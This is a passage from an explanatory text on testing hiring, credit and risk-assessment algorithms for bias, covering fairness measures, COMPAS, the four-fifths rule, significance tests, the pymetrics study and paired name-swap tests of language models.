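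The data had flaws that neither side's choice of measure could fix. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had left too many reoffenders in the data set, which raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error inflated the precision figures but barely changed the error rates, so the gap ProPublica reported remains after the correction. Arrests are also an imperfect record of crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures under which the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, both sides' figures could be misleading.

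Calibration by race also didn't guarantee calibration by sex. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) found that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 were about as risky as men with a 5. A judge who read the score the same way for everyone would have detained some women who were less risky than men the judge released.

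### What the proofs leave open

Testers rarely need the exact equality that the proofs rule out. If group B's base rate were 45% instead of 30%, and the hiring tool's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be 77% for group B and 80% for group A, and the impact ratio would be 0.94. Few people would object to gaps of that size. Kleinberg and colleagues show that meeting all their conditions approximately requires either roughly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, so the conflict shrinks gradually as the groups' base rates get closer.

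Even with a larger difference in base rates, a tester can quantify the trade-offs of each choice. If COMPAS's error rates for Black defendants had matched those for white defendants, its precision would have been about 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones. Whether equal error rates justify an 11-point gap in precision is debatable, but that question is more useful than whether the program can be fair in every sense. Chouldechova suggests that unequal precision may sometimes be the best option. Equalising only one error rate tends to shift the harm, for example from people who don't reoffend to people who do.

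The proofs also take the base rates as given, although these may be wrong. If managers had underrated group B, as in the earlier example, the true base rates might be equal, and a good tool could then pass all five measures. A tester should therefore check the labels before accepting a conflict as unavoidable.

Sometimes the difference is real, perhaps because fewer members of group B could afford the training. The conflict then remains, but that doesn't mean group B should bear the whole burden. An employer might reasonably pay for training, or interview more people and accept lower precision.

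### Who bears which error

The best way to choose a measure is usually to consider who is harmed by each kind of mistake. In the table, a system "misses" someone when it fails to identify that they have the outcome it is meant to detect, such as the ability to do the job or repay the loan.

| Setting | Who suffers if the system misses someone | Who suffers if it wrongly picks someone | Measure to start with |
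|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The qualified applicant | Mostly the employer, who holds a wasted interview | True positive rate, alongside selection rates |
| Credit | The person who would have repaid | The lender, and the borrower who defaults | True positive rate and calibration |
| Medical screening | The ill patient, who goes untreated | The healthy patient, who has unnecessary tests | True positive rate |
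| Fraud investigation | The public purse | The honest claimant | False positive rate |

Failing to recommend a qualified applicant can lose that person a job, which is more serious than taking an hour of the employer's time with an unqualified one. Equal true positive rates suit hiring because they address the more serious error, but they depend on someone's judgement of who is qualified, so the tester should also report selection rates. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions, where an organisation may want, or be legally required, to select equal proportions of each group.

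Credit differs because a wrong approval can hurt the borrower too. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that people who default face fees, penalties and worse access to credit later. A bank that equalised its approval rates by lending to people who probably couldn't repay might harm the group it meant to help. A bank should instead check whether it approves the same share of creditworthy people in each group, and whether people with the same score repay equally often. For applicants it refused, the bank will need some of the indirect evidence on repayment described earlier.

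In medical screening, equal precision can be the wrong goal. Suppose a test detects 90% of cases of a disease and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people, in both groups. The disease affects 2% of one group and 0.5% of the other. Among people who test positive, 27% of those in the first group are ill, compared with 8% in the second. Doctors need to know this when they explain a result. But if they equalised precision by requiring a stronger signal for a positive result in the second group, they would miss more of its ill members.

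Fraud investigation reverses the priorities because being picked is the harm. The welfare office described earlier flags 2% of group A's claims and 3% of group B's. If half of the flagged claims in each group are fraudulent, the office can truthfully report equal precision. Yet for every 10,000 claims from each group, it has investigated 100 honest claimants from group A and 150 from group B.

The severity of the consequences matters as well as the rate. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and made them repay large sums. Some families went through divorce or lost custody of their children, according to Deman (2026), *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*. The system used applicants' nationality as a risk factor, which a tester could have found by reading the list of inputs before calculating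 any measure.

### The objection from the spread of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates are a poor test of fairness even when the labels are correct. In their view, a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same cut-off to everyone. Error rates will usually still differ between groups, because they depend on how people's risks are spread above and below the cut-off. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Error rates average over everyone, while a double standard would show up at the margin, among people close to the cut-off.

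With a cut-off of 50%, the calibrated hiring tool treats two applicants with the same chance of being qualified the same way, whichever group they belong to. But its true positive rate is 92% for group A and 78% for group B, because a larger share of group B's qualified applicants have a score of 10%. To raise group B's rate to 92%, the employer would have to interview 82 of the 130 people from group B with that score, while rejecting all 400 people from group A with the same score. This would be a double standard, and probably direct discrimination.

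Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point with the Broward County data. Suppose society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a cut-off of 25% risk. Given that trade-off, the best way to equalise false positive rates would be to set the cut-off at about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, as its next sentences make clear.) This rule would be too strict for white defendants, and it would expose Black communities to more violent crime, because more high-risk Black defendants would be released and most victims know their attacker.

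A false positive rate can also improve for bad reasons. Suppose a court detains 100 of 200 Black defendants who would not have reoffended, a rate of 50%. The police then start arresting more Black people for minor drug offences, and the court releases 200 of them, none of whom would have reoffended. The rate falls to 25%, but nobody is better off and 200 people have an arrest record. Worse predictions can have a similar effect. When Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk estimates for Black defendants, the false positive rates became equal only once those estimates were barely better than chance.

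The weak point of the argument is the phrase "as accurately as possible", because somebody chooses what information the model uses. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves give the example of a bank that scores applicants by postcode alone. Suppose that, in both ethnic groups, half the applicants in a poor area have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half have a 30% chance. The area's score of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but a bank with a single cut-off of 70% refuses everyone there, including the people with a 90% chance. If most of those people belong to group B, the bank passes the single-standard test while refusing many creditworthy members of that group. Comparing true positive rates would reveal this, provided the bank could find out who would have repaid.

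Better information also makes the objection less important. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, the problem shrinks as a classifier becomes more accurate. Still, a gap in error rates doesn't prove that a model has less information about one group. In Broward County, the estimates ranked Black defendants by risk slightly more accurately than they ranked white defendants, yet the two groups' false positive rates were far apart.

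Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that biased labels can corrupt the risk estimates, and that a single cut-off may be wrong if errors harm some groups more than others. A gap in error rates is therefore a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of a double standard. The tester can then compare how often people just above the cut-off in each group turn out to be qualified. If those from group B are qualified far more often than those from group A, the employer has probably held group B to a higher standard. This comparison needs enough people near the cut-off and labels that the tester trusts.

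### Which measures fit which legal tests

Changing only the name on an application tests for direct discrimination much better than any of the five measures. A claim of indirect discrimination starts with a comparison of outcomes, so selection rates matter first. Error rates and precision matter next, when the employer has to justify the practice and the applicant can dispute who counted as qualified.

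European courts have not settled on one way to compare outcomes. The EU Court of Justice's *Seymour-Smith* case concerned a British rule that workers needed two years' employment to claim unfair dismissal. The Court said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men who could and could not meet the requirement with the same proportions for women. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) call this approach the "gold standard" in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*.

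In that case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could meet the requirement, and the Court considered the difference too small to show indirect discrimination. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.89, which is above four-fifths. The gap looks larger when measured by exclusion, because the rule shut out 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men, so women were 38% more likely to be excluded.

The Court has often not followed its own standard. In *Bilka*, a case about a company pension scheme that excluded part-time workers, it looked only at the people excluded. The company had shown that women received 81.3% of the pensions and made up 72% of the workforce.

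Wachter and colleagues find that courts have in many cases effectively checked whether the protected group makes up most of the people at a disadvantage. That check works tolerably for women, who are about half the population, but does not work for minorities. In the worked example, group B makes up 124 of the 624 applicants the hiring tool rejects, or 20%. Even if the tool rejected all 200 members of group B, they would be only 29% of those rejected. Wachter and colleagues recommend comparing the group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the successful ones, which is 13% here. The first share is larger whenever the group's selection rate is below everyone else's.

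### Holding other factors constant

A difference in selection rates may have an innocent explanation, such as the jobs for which people applied. Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity as standard evidence in European cases. The tester divides people by a factor R, such as the job, and calculates two shares for each value of R:

A(R) = protected group's share of the successful people with R

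D(R) = protected group's share of the unsuccessful people with R

The group is at a disadvantage where D(R) is greater than A(R). The measure needs no record of who was really qualified.

One example is the University of California, Berkeley, where 44% of men and 35% of women who applied for graduate study in the 1970s were admitted. The table uses published data for six departments.

| Department | Applicants | Women's share of those admitted | Women's share of those rejected |
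|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 15% | 6% |
| B | 545 | 5% | 4% |
| C | 918 | 63% | 66% |
| D | 792 | 49% | 47% |
| E | 584 | 64% | 68% |
| F | 714 | 52% | 47% |
| All six, added together | 4,486 | 32% | 46% |
| All six, weighted average | 4,486 | 42% | 40% |

The combined admissions figures for all departments suggest a strong bias against women, but an average weighted by each department's number of applicants suggests a slight bias in their favour. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

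It is hard to decide which factors a tester may hold constant, because the wrong choice can hide any discrimination. For example, an employer with an unnecessary minimum height treats men and women of the same height identically. A test that holds height constant will therefore find no disparity, even though the women are complaining about the height rule itself.

Ferrara uses education as an example of a legitimate factor that can explain a difference between men and women in hiring. But the demand for a high school diploma in *Griggs* was itself unlawful, so education can explain a gap only to the extent that the work requires it.

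Earlier discrimination can also affect the factors an analysis adjusts for. Among defendants in the Broward County data who didn't reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Chouldechova found that adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.7. If the police had stopped and arrested Black people more readily in the past, part of that reduction would come from treating the effects of unequal policing as a legitimate reason for higher ratings.

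It is safest to hold a factor constant when the decision genuinely requires that factor and the organisation did not help create the difference between groups. Wachter and colleagues leave it to the courts to decide which factors to hold constant. A tester who can't wait for a court should report the gap between groups with and without each adjustment, and explain why each adjustment was made.

### Fixed in advance or argued case by case

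European judges decide in each case whom to compare, which evidence counts and how large a disadvantage must be. They have deliberately avoided a general formula, and Wachter and colleagues call their approach "contextual equality". The Court of Justice, for instance, rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied throughout Germany. Sometimes the court needs no statistics. In *Schnorbus*, it could see that a preference for applicants who had done compulsory military service would disadvantage women, because only men had to serve.

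This flexibility makes sense because the same gap can be trivial in an advertising system and intolerable in a benefits system, and because a claimant with little money would struggle in a "battle of numbers" against a large company. Wachter and colleagues add that judges and regulators, unlike software developers, have the democratic legitimacy to decide how much inequality is acceptable.

But an algorithm's discrimination often can't be detected without statistics, and a developer can't ask a judge before every release. Leaving the measure open also lets developers choose one they will pass, the drawback already described for the AI Act. A single fixed measure, however, would be wrong for some settings, as equal precision would be for many medical tests.

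Wachter and colleagues propose that every organisation calculate conditional demographic disparity in the same way, and that a court decide which factors to accept and whether the remaining gap is unlawful. This is a sensible minimum, but it would not detect a tool that selects the right number of people from each group but the wrong individuals. Where reliable labels exist, a tester should also measure the rate of whichever error does the most harm in the setting where the tool is used.

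An organisation can commit to a main measure before the test and still let others assess the system by a different one, by publishing four counts for each group: people correctly picked, wrongly picked, correctly passed over and wrongly passed over. Anyone can calculate selection rates, error rates and precision from these counts. ProPublica published them for COMPAS, so ProPublica's critics could use the same data to argue for a different measure.

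## Deciding whether a difference is real and large enough

The hiring tool in the worked example recommended 50% of group A and 38% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.76. Before acting on that gap, the tester has to check whether chance could have produced it and whether it is large enough to matter. Even a very large gap may be due to chance if there are only 20 applicants, while a gap of half a percentage point among 200,000 can be real but too small to matter.

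### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

The best-known test of whether a difference is large enough to matter is the four-fifths rule. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed employment discrimination but left unclear whether employers could keep using aptitude tests that had unequal effects by race. Several federal agencies wrote different guidelines, and in 1978 four of them, including the EEOC and the Justice Department, jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. These require an employer whose procedure has an "adverse impact" on a racial, ethnic or sex group to validate the procedure by showing that it measures or predicts job performance. Validation was technical and expensive, so employers badly wanted to know how large a difference counted as adverse impact.

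Under section 1607.4 of the EEOC's regulations (2024), federal agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, but generally not a higher rate. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a recruitment drive brought in unusual applicants from one group. If the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at the same procedure's results elsewhere.

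Raghavan and Kim argue in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the four-fifths rule has never been a legal rule. The agencies meant it as a rule of thumb for choosing which employers to investigate, and the guidelines expressly exclude using it to resolve individual complaints. Many developers nevertheless now treat 0.8 as the legal definition of discrimination.

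The EEOC projected that its withdrawal of the guidelines would become final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, though other agencies could keep applying them. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its regulations on 31 July.

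The rule's main weakness is that it doesn't account for the number of people. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of male and 20% of female applicants, a ratio of 0.67. One firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and the other hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated adverse impact against men. The small firm would have failed the rule however it divided its five hires between men and women, because the most even split is three and two.

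A fair tool can fail the four-fifths rule by chance. If a tool gives every applicant the same 20% chance of selection, the selection rate for a group of 50 will still fall below four-fifths of the rate for a group of 1,000 about a quarter of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, written when the rule was new, found that it could often produce large errors, both missing real differences and raising false alarms. In the simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, the rule often signalled adverse impact where the groups did not differ, and adding a significance test removed many of these false alarms. In the example above, adding the test would cut the false alarm rate from about 25% to about 2%.

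The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A gap of ten percentage points gives a ratio of 0.5 if the selection rates are 20% and 10%, but 0.89, which passes, if they are 90% and 80%.

### Testing for chance

The usual check for chance is the two-proportion z-test. It compares the gap between two selection rates with the gap that chance alone would typically produce. The tester first calculates p, the selection rate for both groups together, which in the worked example is 576 / 1,200 = 0.48. Then, with n for the number of applicants in each group:

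z = (rate A − rate B) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B))

z = 0.12 / √(0.48 × 0.52 × (1/1,000 + 1/200)) = 0.12 / 0.0387 = 3.1

If the tool's underlying rate were the same for both groups, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in only about 5% of samples. A gap whose z falls outside that range is called "statistically significant at the 5% level". If the rates were the same, a z of 3.1 or more in either direction would occur in about 1 in 500 samples, and this probability is called the p-value. The p-value is not the probability that the tool is fair, which no test of this kind can provide.

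The 38% is exact for these 200 people, because the tool gives the same answer every time it reads the same application. Chance matters when we use that figure to estimate the rate for other people, such as next year's applicants, because a slightly different 200 people would have produced a slightly different rate.

The table shows why a tester needs both the ratio and z.

| Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio | z |
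|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 76 of 200 | 0.76 | 3.1 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 19 of 50 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 98 of 200 | 0.98 | 0.3 |
| 50,000 of 100,000 | 49,000 of 100,000 | 0.98 | 4.5 |

The gap in the last row is almost certainly real, but few people would redesign a tool over it. Nearly every difference will be statistically significant for a vendor with millions of records, so it should pay more attention to size. One useful measure is the shortfall, which is how many more people from group B the tool would have recommended at group A's rate. In the first row, it is 24 people out of 200.

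For two groups, the chi-squared test is equivalent to the z-test, and its result equals z squared. Fisher's exact test is better when the counts are very small. It calculates the probability of every possible split of the recommendations between the groups, then adds up the probabilities of the splits that are at least as unlikely as the actual one.

### Why a non-significant result does not clear a tool

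With 50 people in group B and 19 of them recommended, z is 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The tool still recommends 38% of group B, as before, but there is less evidence of a difference, so a vendor might report that it "found no significant bias".

A confidence interval makes this easier to see, because it gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. With x for the number of people recommended from each group, an approximate 95% interval runs from the measured ratio divided by e^(1.96 × s) to the ratio multiplied by it, where:

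s = √((1 − rate A)/x_A + (1 − rate B)/x_B)

When the tool recommends 19 of 50 people in group B, the interval for the ratio runs from 0.53 to 1.09. The tool might slightly favour group B, or it might recommend its members about half as often as group A's. When it recommends 76 of 200, the interval is 0.63 to 0.92. The gap is probably real, because the interval excludes 1. But the interval includes 0.8, so even the larger sample is too small to show whether the true ratio is below four-fifths. A z-test against equal rates does not test whether the ratio is below that threshold.

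Small tests also often miss real gaps. If the true rates are 50% for group A and 38% for group B, a test with 1,000 people from group A and 50 from group B has about a 38% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 200 people from group B, the chance is about 88%.

A tester who has set 0.8 as the lowest acceptable ratio can use the approach the FDA takes with pulse oximeters and pass the tool only if the whole confidence interval for the ratio is above 0.8. The tool fails if the whole interval is below 0.8. If the interval includes 0.8, the tester needs more data.

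### One job or all jobs together

The result also depends on which decisions the tester counts together. Suppose an employer uses the tool for two jobs.

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Job 2 | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Both | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

In each job, one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the other's, and the difference is statistically significant (z = 2.9). The differences cancel out when the two jobs are pooled, because the tool favors group B in job 1 and disfavors it in job 2. But a group B applicant for job 2 doesn't benefit from the higher selection rate in job 1.

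Testing each job separately can also hide a gap. Suppose an employer fills ten jobs, and for each one the tool recommends 10 of 20 applicants from group A and 7 of 20 from group B. In each job z is about 1.0, so none of the ten tests finds a statistically significant difference, even though group B is recommended at a lower rate every time.

A standard remedy is the Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the groups within each job and then adds up the results. In each of the ten jobs, the tool recommends 17 of 40 people. Half the applicants are from group B, so equal treatment would give the group 8.5 recommendations on average. Group B gets 7, so the shortfall is 1.5 per job and 15 over the ten jobs, about three times what chance would typically produce. The test would also correctly show no difference in the earlier example where group B had mostly applied for the job that was harder to get.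 But in the two-job table above, a shortfall in one job would cancel a surplus in the other, so the tester also has to look at each job separately.

### Many comparisons at once

An employer that tests a tool for bias in a hundred jobs at the 5% significance level should expect about five significant gaps even if the tool treats everyone alike. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. It makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real gaps.

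The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps that a tester flags, here to 5%. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests and multiplied by 0.05. The tester then flags the job with the largest p-value that is within its limit, and all jobs with smaller p-values. For ten jobs, the first five might look like this.

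| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |

If the other five p-values are all above 0.2, the tester flags four jobs with the correction, five without it, and only two with Bonferroni's limit of 0.005.

### The pymetrics study

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to real screening decisions. Their records covered 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications.

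Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the study counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, 58% of the applicants for a position passed. The employer made the final decision but was unlikely to consider applicants who did not pass, since a position attracted about 2,400 applications on average.

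Pooled across positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and no racial group's ratio fell below 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar pooled results. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They flagged a position if a group's selection rate was less than 0.8 times that of the most selected group and z was at least 1.96, and then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

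| Group | Recommended, all positions | Positions tested | Flagged before correction | Flagged after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to positions flagged after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

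The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions tested for Black applicants, not of all 1,746. The 25.9% is a share of applications. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), describes it as a share of Black applicants, but according to the paper, 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one flagged position. If the models had recommended every group in the flagged positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed.

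The flagged positions made up a tenth of the positions but a quarter of the applications because they were popular. They drew about 490 applications each from Black applicants, compared with at most about 170 at the other positions tested. Part of that difference comes from the method, because a gap of a given size is more likely to reach significance where more people applied. Some positions with few Black applicants may have had gaps just as wide.

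Sorting positions into broad occupations was not enough to reveal the problem. The ratios for whole occupations stayed above 0.8 except in architecture and engineering, where they were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. The researchers conclude that auditors should measure adverse impact position by position, which New York City's rules on pooled data do not require. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told HR Dive that she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice. The company had tried to remove bias from every model before using it.

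The evidence that pooling hid gaps is strong because both analyses use the same recommendations. It is less certain what the gaps mean. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues reasonably expect this to make their count of affected people too low, but the measured rates could be too high or too low if applicants who stated their race differed from those who didn't. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, so the study partly applies American categories and an American standard to jobs in places such as London.

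The researchers also had no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well, so they can't say whether the games predicted performance, whether an employer could have justified the gaps, or whether an equally useful model would have had smaller ones. They don't know whom the employers hired. The Stanford summary's statement that such tools "increase racial bias" goes further than the data, because the study did not measure what the same employers would have done without the software. The study's results concern one vendor's games up to 2022 and may not hold for software that reads CVs.

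Comparing groups within each position doesn't show how often the same person is rejected everywhere they apply. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% weren't recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average in the study, the share would have been about 3%. The vendor stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so a poor result also counted in later applications during that period. This pattern doesn't prove discrimination, since consistent software will also reject unsuitable people consistently, but an employer can't detect it by looking only at its own applicants.

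### Small intersectional groups

Gaps between subgroups can also cancel out when results are compared by one characteristic at a time. Suppose a tool recommends 30 of 100 Black women, 50 of 100 Black men, 50 of 100 white women and 30 of 100 white men. The rate is 40% for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants, but the tool recommends Black women much less often than Black men or white women.

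Groups shrink quickly as a tester combines characteristics. Two sexes, seven ethnic groups, three age bands and a yes-or-no question on disability make 84 groups. An employer with 1,200 applicants would have an average of 14 people in each. With so many small groups, some will have low rates by chance. If a tool recommends half of all applicants and there are 14 groups of 50 people, the highest group rate will typically be about 62% and the lowest about 38%, a ratio of 0.61.

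New York City's made-up audit has the same difficulty. Native American women are the only group below four-fifths, with a ratio of 0.789, but there are only 17 of them and z is 0.9. Black men pass with a ratio of 0.806, even though the evidence of a gap is stronger for them, with 226 men and a z of 2.5. That gap would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for 13 comparisons with the top group, so a careful auditor would collect more data on both groups before drawing a conclusion about either.

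Bommasani and colleagues also divided their racial groups by sex. After correction, they flagged 56 positions for Black women and 71 for Black men. These positions received 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's, compared with 26% when they treated Black applicants as one group. Some of the increase may come from the method, because the highest selection rate tends to rise when there are more groups, which makes every other group look worse by comparison.

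The simplest remedy for small groups is to set a minimum size, below which the tester reports the counts but draws no conclusion. This prevents many false alarms but leaves some people out of the test. The minimum of 30 in the pymetrics study helped to exclude more than half the positions from the test for Black applicants. As the paper describes it, the minimum applies to the position as a whole, so a position with 28 white and 2 Black applicants could still qualify. A minimum for each group would be safer. The results should list "too few to test" as a separate category, not as a pass.

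Corrections for multiple tests further reduce false alarms but also miss more real gaps. In the pymetrics data, 54 of the 136 positions flagged for Black applicants were no longer flagged after the correction. The researchers note that the uncorrected list may matter just as much to a regulator, who can choose to investigate one suspicious employer.

A statistical model can also borrow strength across groups, which means using results from similar groups to steady the estimate for a small one. In a simple version:

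estimate = (recommended + k × rate for the wider group) / (applicants + k)

The constant k reflects how alike the small groups are, and a full model estimates it from the data. Suppose k is 40 and the tool recommends 38% of group B as a whole, but only 2 of its 10 women over fifty. The estimate for these women is (2 + 15.2) / 50 = 34%, rather than the raw rate of 20%. If the tool had recommended 40 of 200 such women, the estimate would be 23%, because a larger sample carries more weight.

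Such estimates are more accurate on average, but they pull the estimate for an unusual group towards those for the other groups. If the tool treats older women from group B far worse than anyone else, the model will understate the harm until there is enough data about them. The estimates are useful for deciding which groups to study next, but they are poor evidence that a tool is unbiased. The tester should publish the raw counts beside them.

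### What courts accept as evidence

American courts have generally refused to treat 0.8 as a legal test. Raghavan and Kim cite a 1988 Supreme Court opinion that described it as no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. In later cases, a ratio below 0.8 has not always been enough to establish a claim, particularly with small samples, and a ratio above it has not always protected the employer. Judges look at statistical significance instead, often using Fisher's exact test or the chi-squared test with a cut-off of 10%, 5% or 1%. Some also ask whether the gap is large enough to matter in practice. According to Raghavan and Kim, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), which covers AI hiring tools, also warned that the four-fifths rule should not replace a significance test.

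*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, would treat a gap as relevant only if it helps to show that an employer probably discriminated on purpose. The opinion still accepts statistics as evidence of intent, for example in a claim that an employer has a pattern of discriminating, and it does not cover age discrimination. It also objects that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group. This is nearly inevitable with many groups and small numbers, as the even-handed tool with 14 groups shows. That is a good reason to require a gap to be both statistically significant and above a minimum size, but it does little to justify ignoring gaps that meet both requirements.

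EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. The directives on indirect discrimination refer to a "particular disadvantage" without giving a number, and judges have rarely supplied one. Mittelstadt lists some of the phrases they use instead, such as "considerably more", "far more" and "almost exclusively women", and considers it difficult or impossible to turn these into thresholds.

In *Enderby*, a 1993 equal pay case, the EU Court of Justice left national courts to decide whether the statistics cover enough people, whether they reflect a passing or accidental pattern, and whether they seem significant overall. These are questions about chance, but the Court did not prescribe a test or a cut-off. Mittelstadt reports that courts generally accept statistics in discrimination cases but have rejected particular figures in disputes over pay, redundancy and segregation.

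There is no threshold mainly because European judges decide case by case, as described earlier. Mittelstadt advises equality bodies not to look for one threshold for all systems either. He recommends that they insist on consistent evidence from every provider, covering several measures and both broad and intersectional groups, and leave the judgement to the individual case.

In *Seymour-Smith*, the European Court of Justice said that a smaller disparity could also be evidence of indirect discrimination if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period. Suppose an employer's tool recommends 265 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women every year. The ratio is 0.94 and z is about 0.9, so the difference is not statistically significant in any single year. When five years of data are combined, z is 2.1, which is significant at the 5% level, but an employer that kept only its latest audit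 could not run that test.

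## Testing language models in realistic use

Each pymetrics model scored applicants for one position, but general-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have many uses. One customer may use a model to rank CVs, another to answer questions about loans and a third to write bedtime stories. Someone testing the model alone therefore has no particular decision to examine and no fixed population to sample. The developer doesn't know about most of the uses. The output is usually free text, so the tester must also convert it into something countable, such as a yes or no, before calculating any rate.

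For these reasons, *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) calls for information about how systems behave under different designs and inputs, rather than prescribing an outcome such as a four-fifths ratio. That makes sense for a developer, but an employer that has built the model into a hiring tool is in a better position to test for bias. It can test a specific decision, pool of applicants and fixed prompt (the text the model receives) together.

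Punzi and colleagues describe recruitment software in which a language model can extract facts from CVs, score applicants and draw up the shortlist, so the test should cover all three steps.

### Paired tests

The name swap described earlier is a paired test, in which two inputs differ only in a signal of group membership. The method comes from experiments on human employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with made-up CVs. CVs with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points within employers.

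Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the later experiment with 14 language models in place of the employers. They made four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real job adverts, or 24,024 pairs, and asked each model whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. Only pairs in which the two answers differ contribute to the gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, only the white-named candidate got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate in 443:

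gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across model generations, but they tested only one model from the older generation. The models also received only the company, job title, place and date of each advert, so the results might differ with a full job description.

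Names are an imperfect signal of race. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that names also convey education, income and citizenship. If the Black names in a test are more common in poor families and the white names in rich ones, the gap in results mixes the effects of race and class. Testers can reduce this problem by using many names per group and choosing names with similar class associations across groups.

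Keita and colleagues' own experiment shows how easily test CVs can come to differ in more than sex and ethnicity. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a short recommendation. When told to consider the entire profile, every model gave the men's versions a higher average salary, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the CVs also described men with adjectives such as "decisive" and women with adjectives such as "empathetic".

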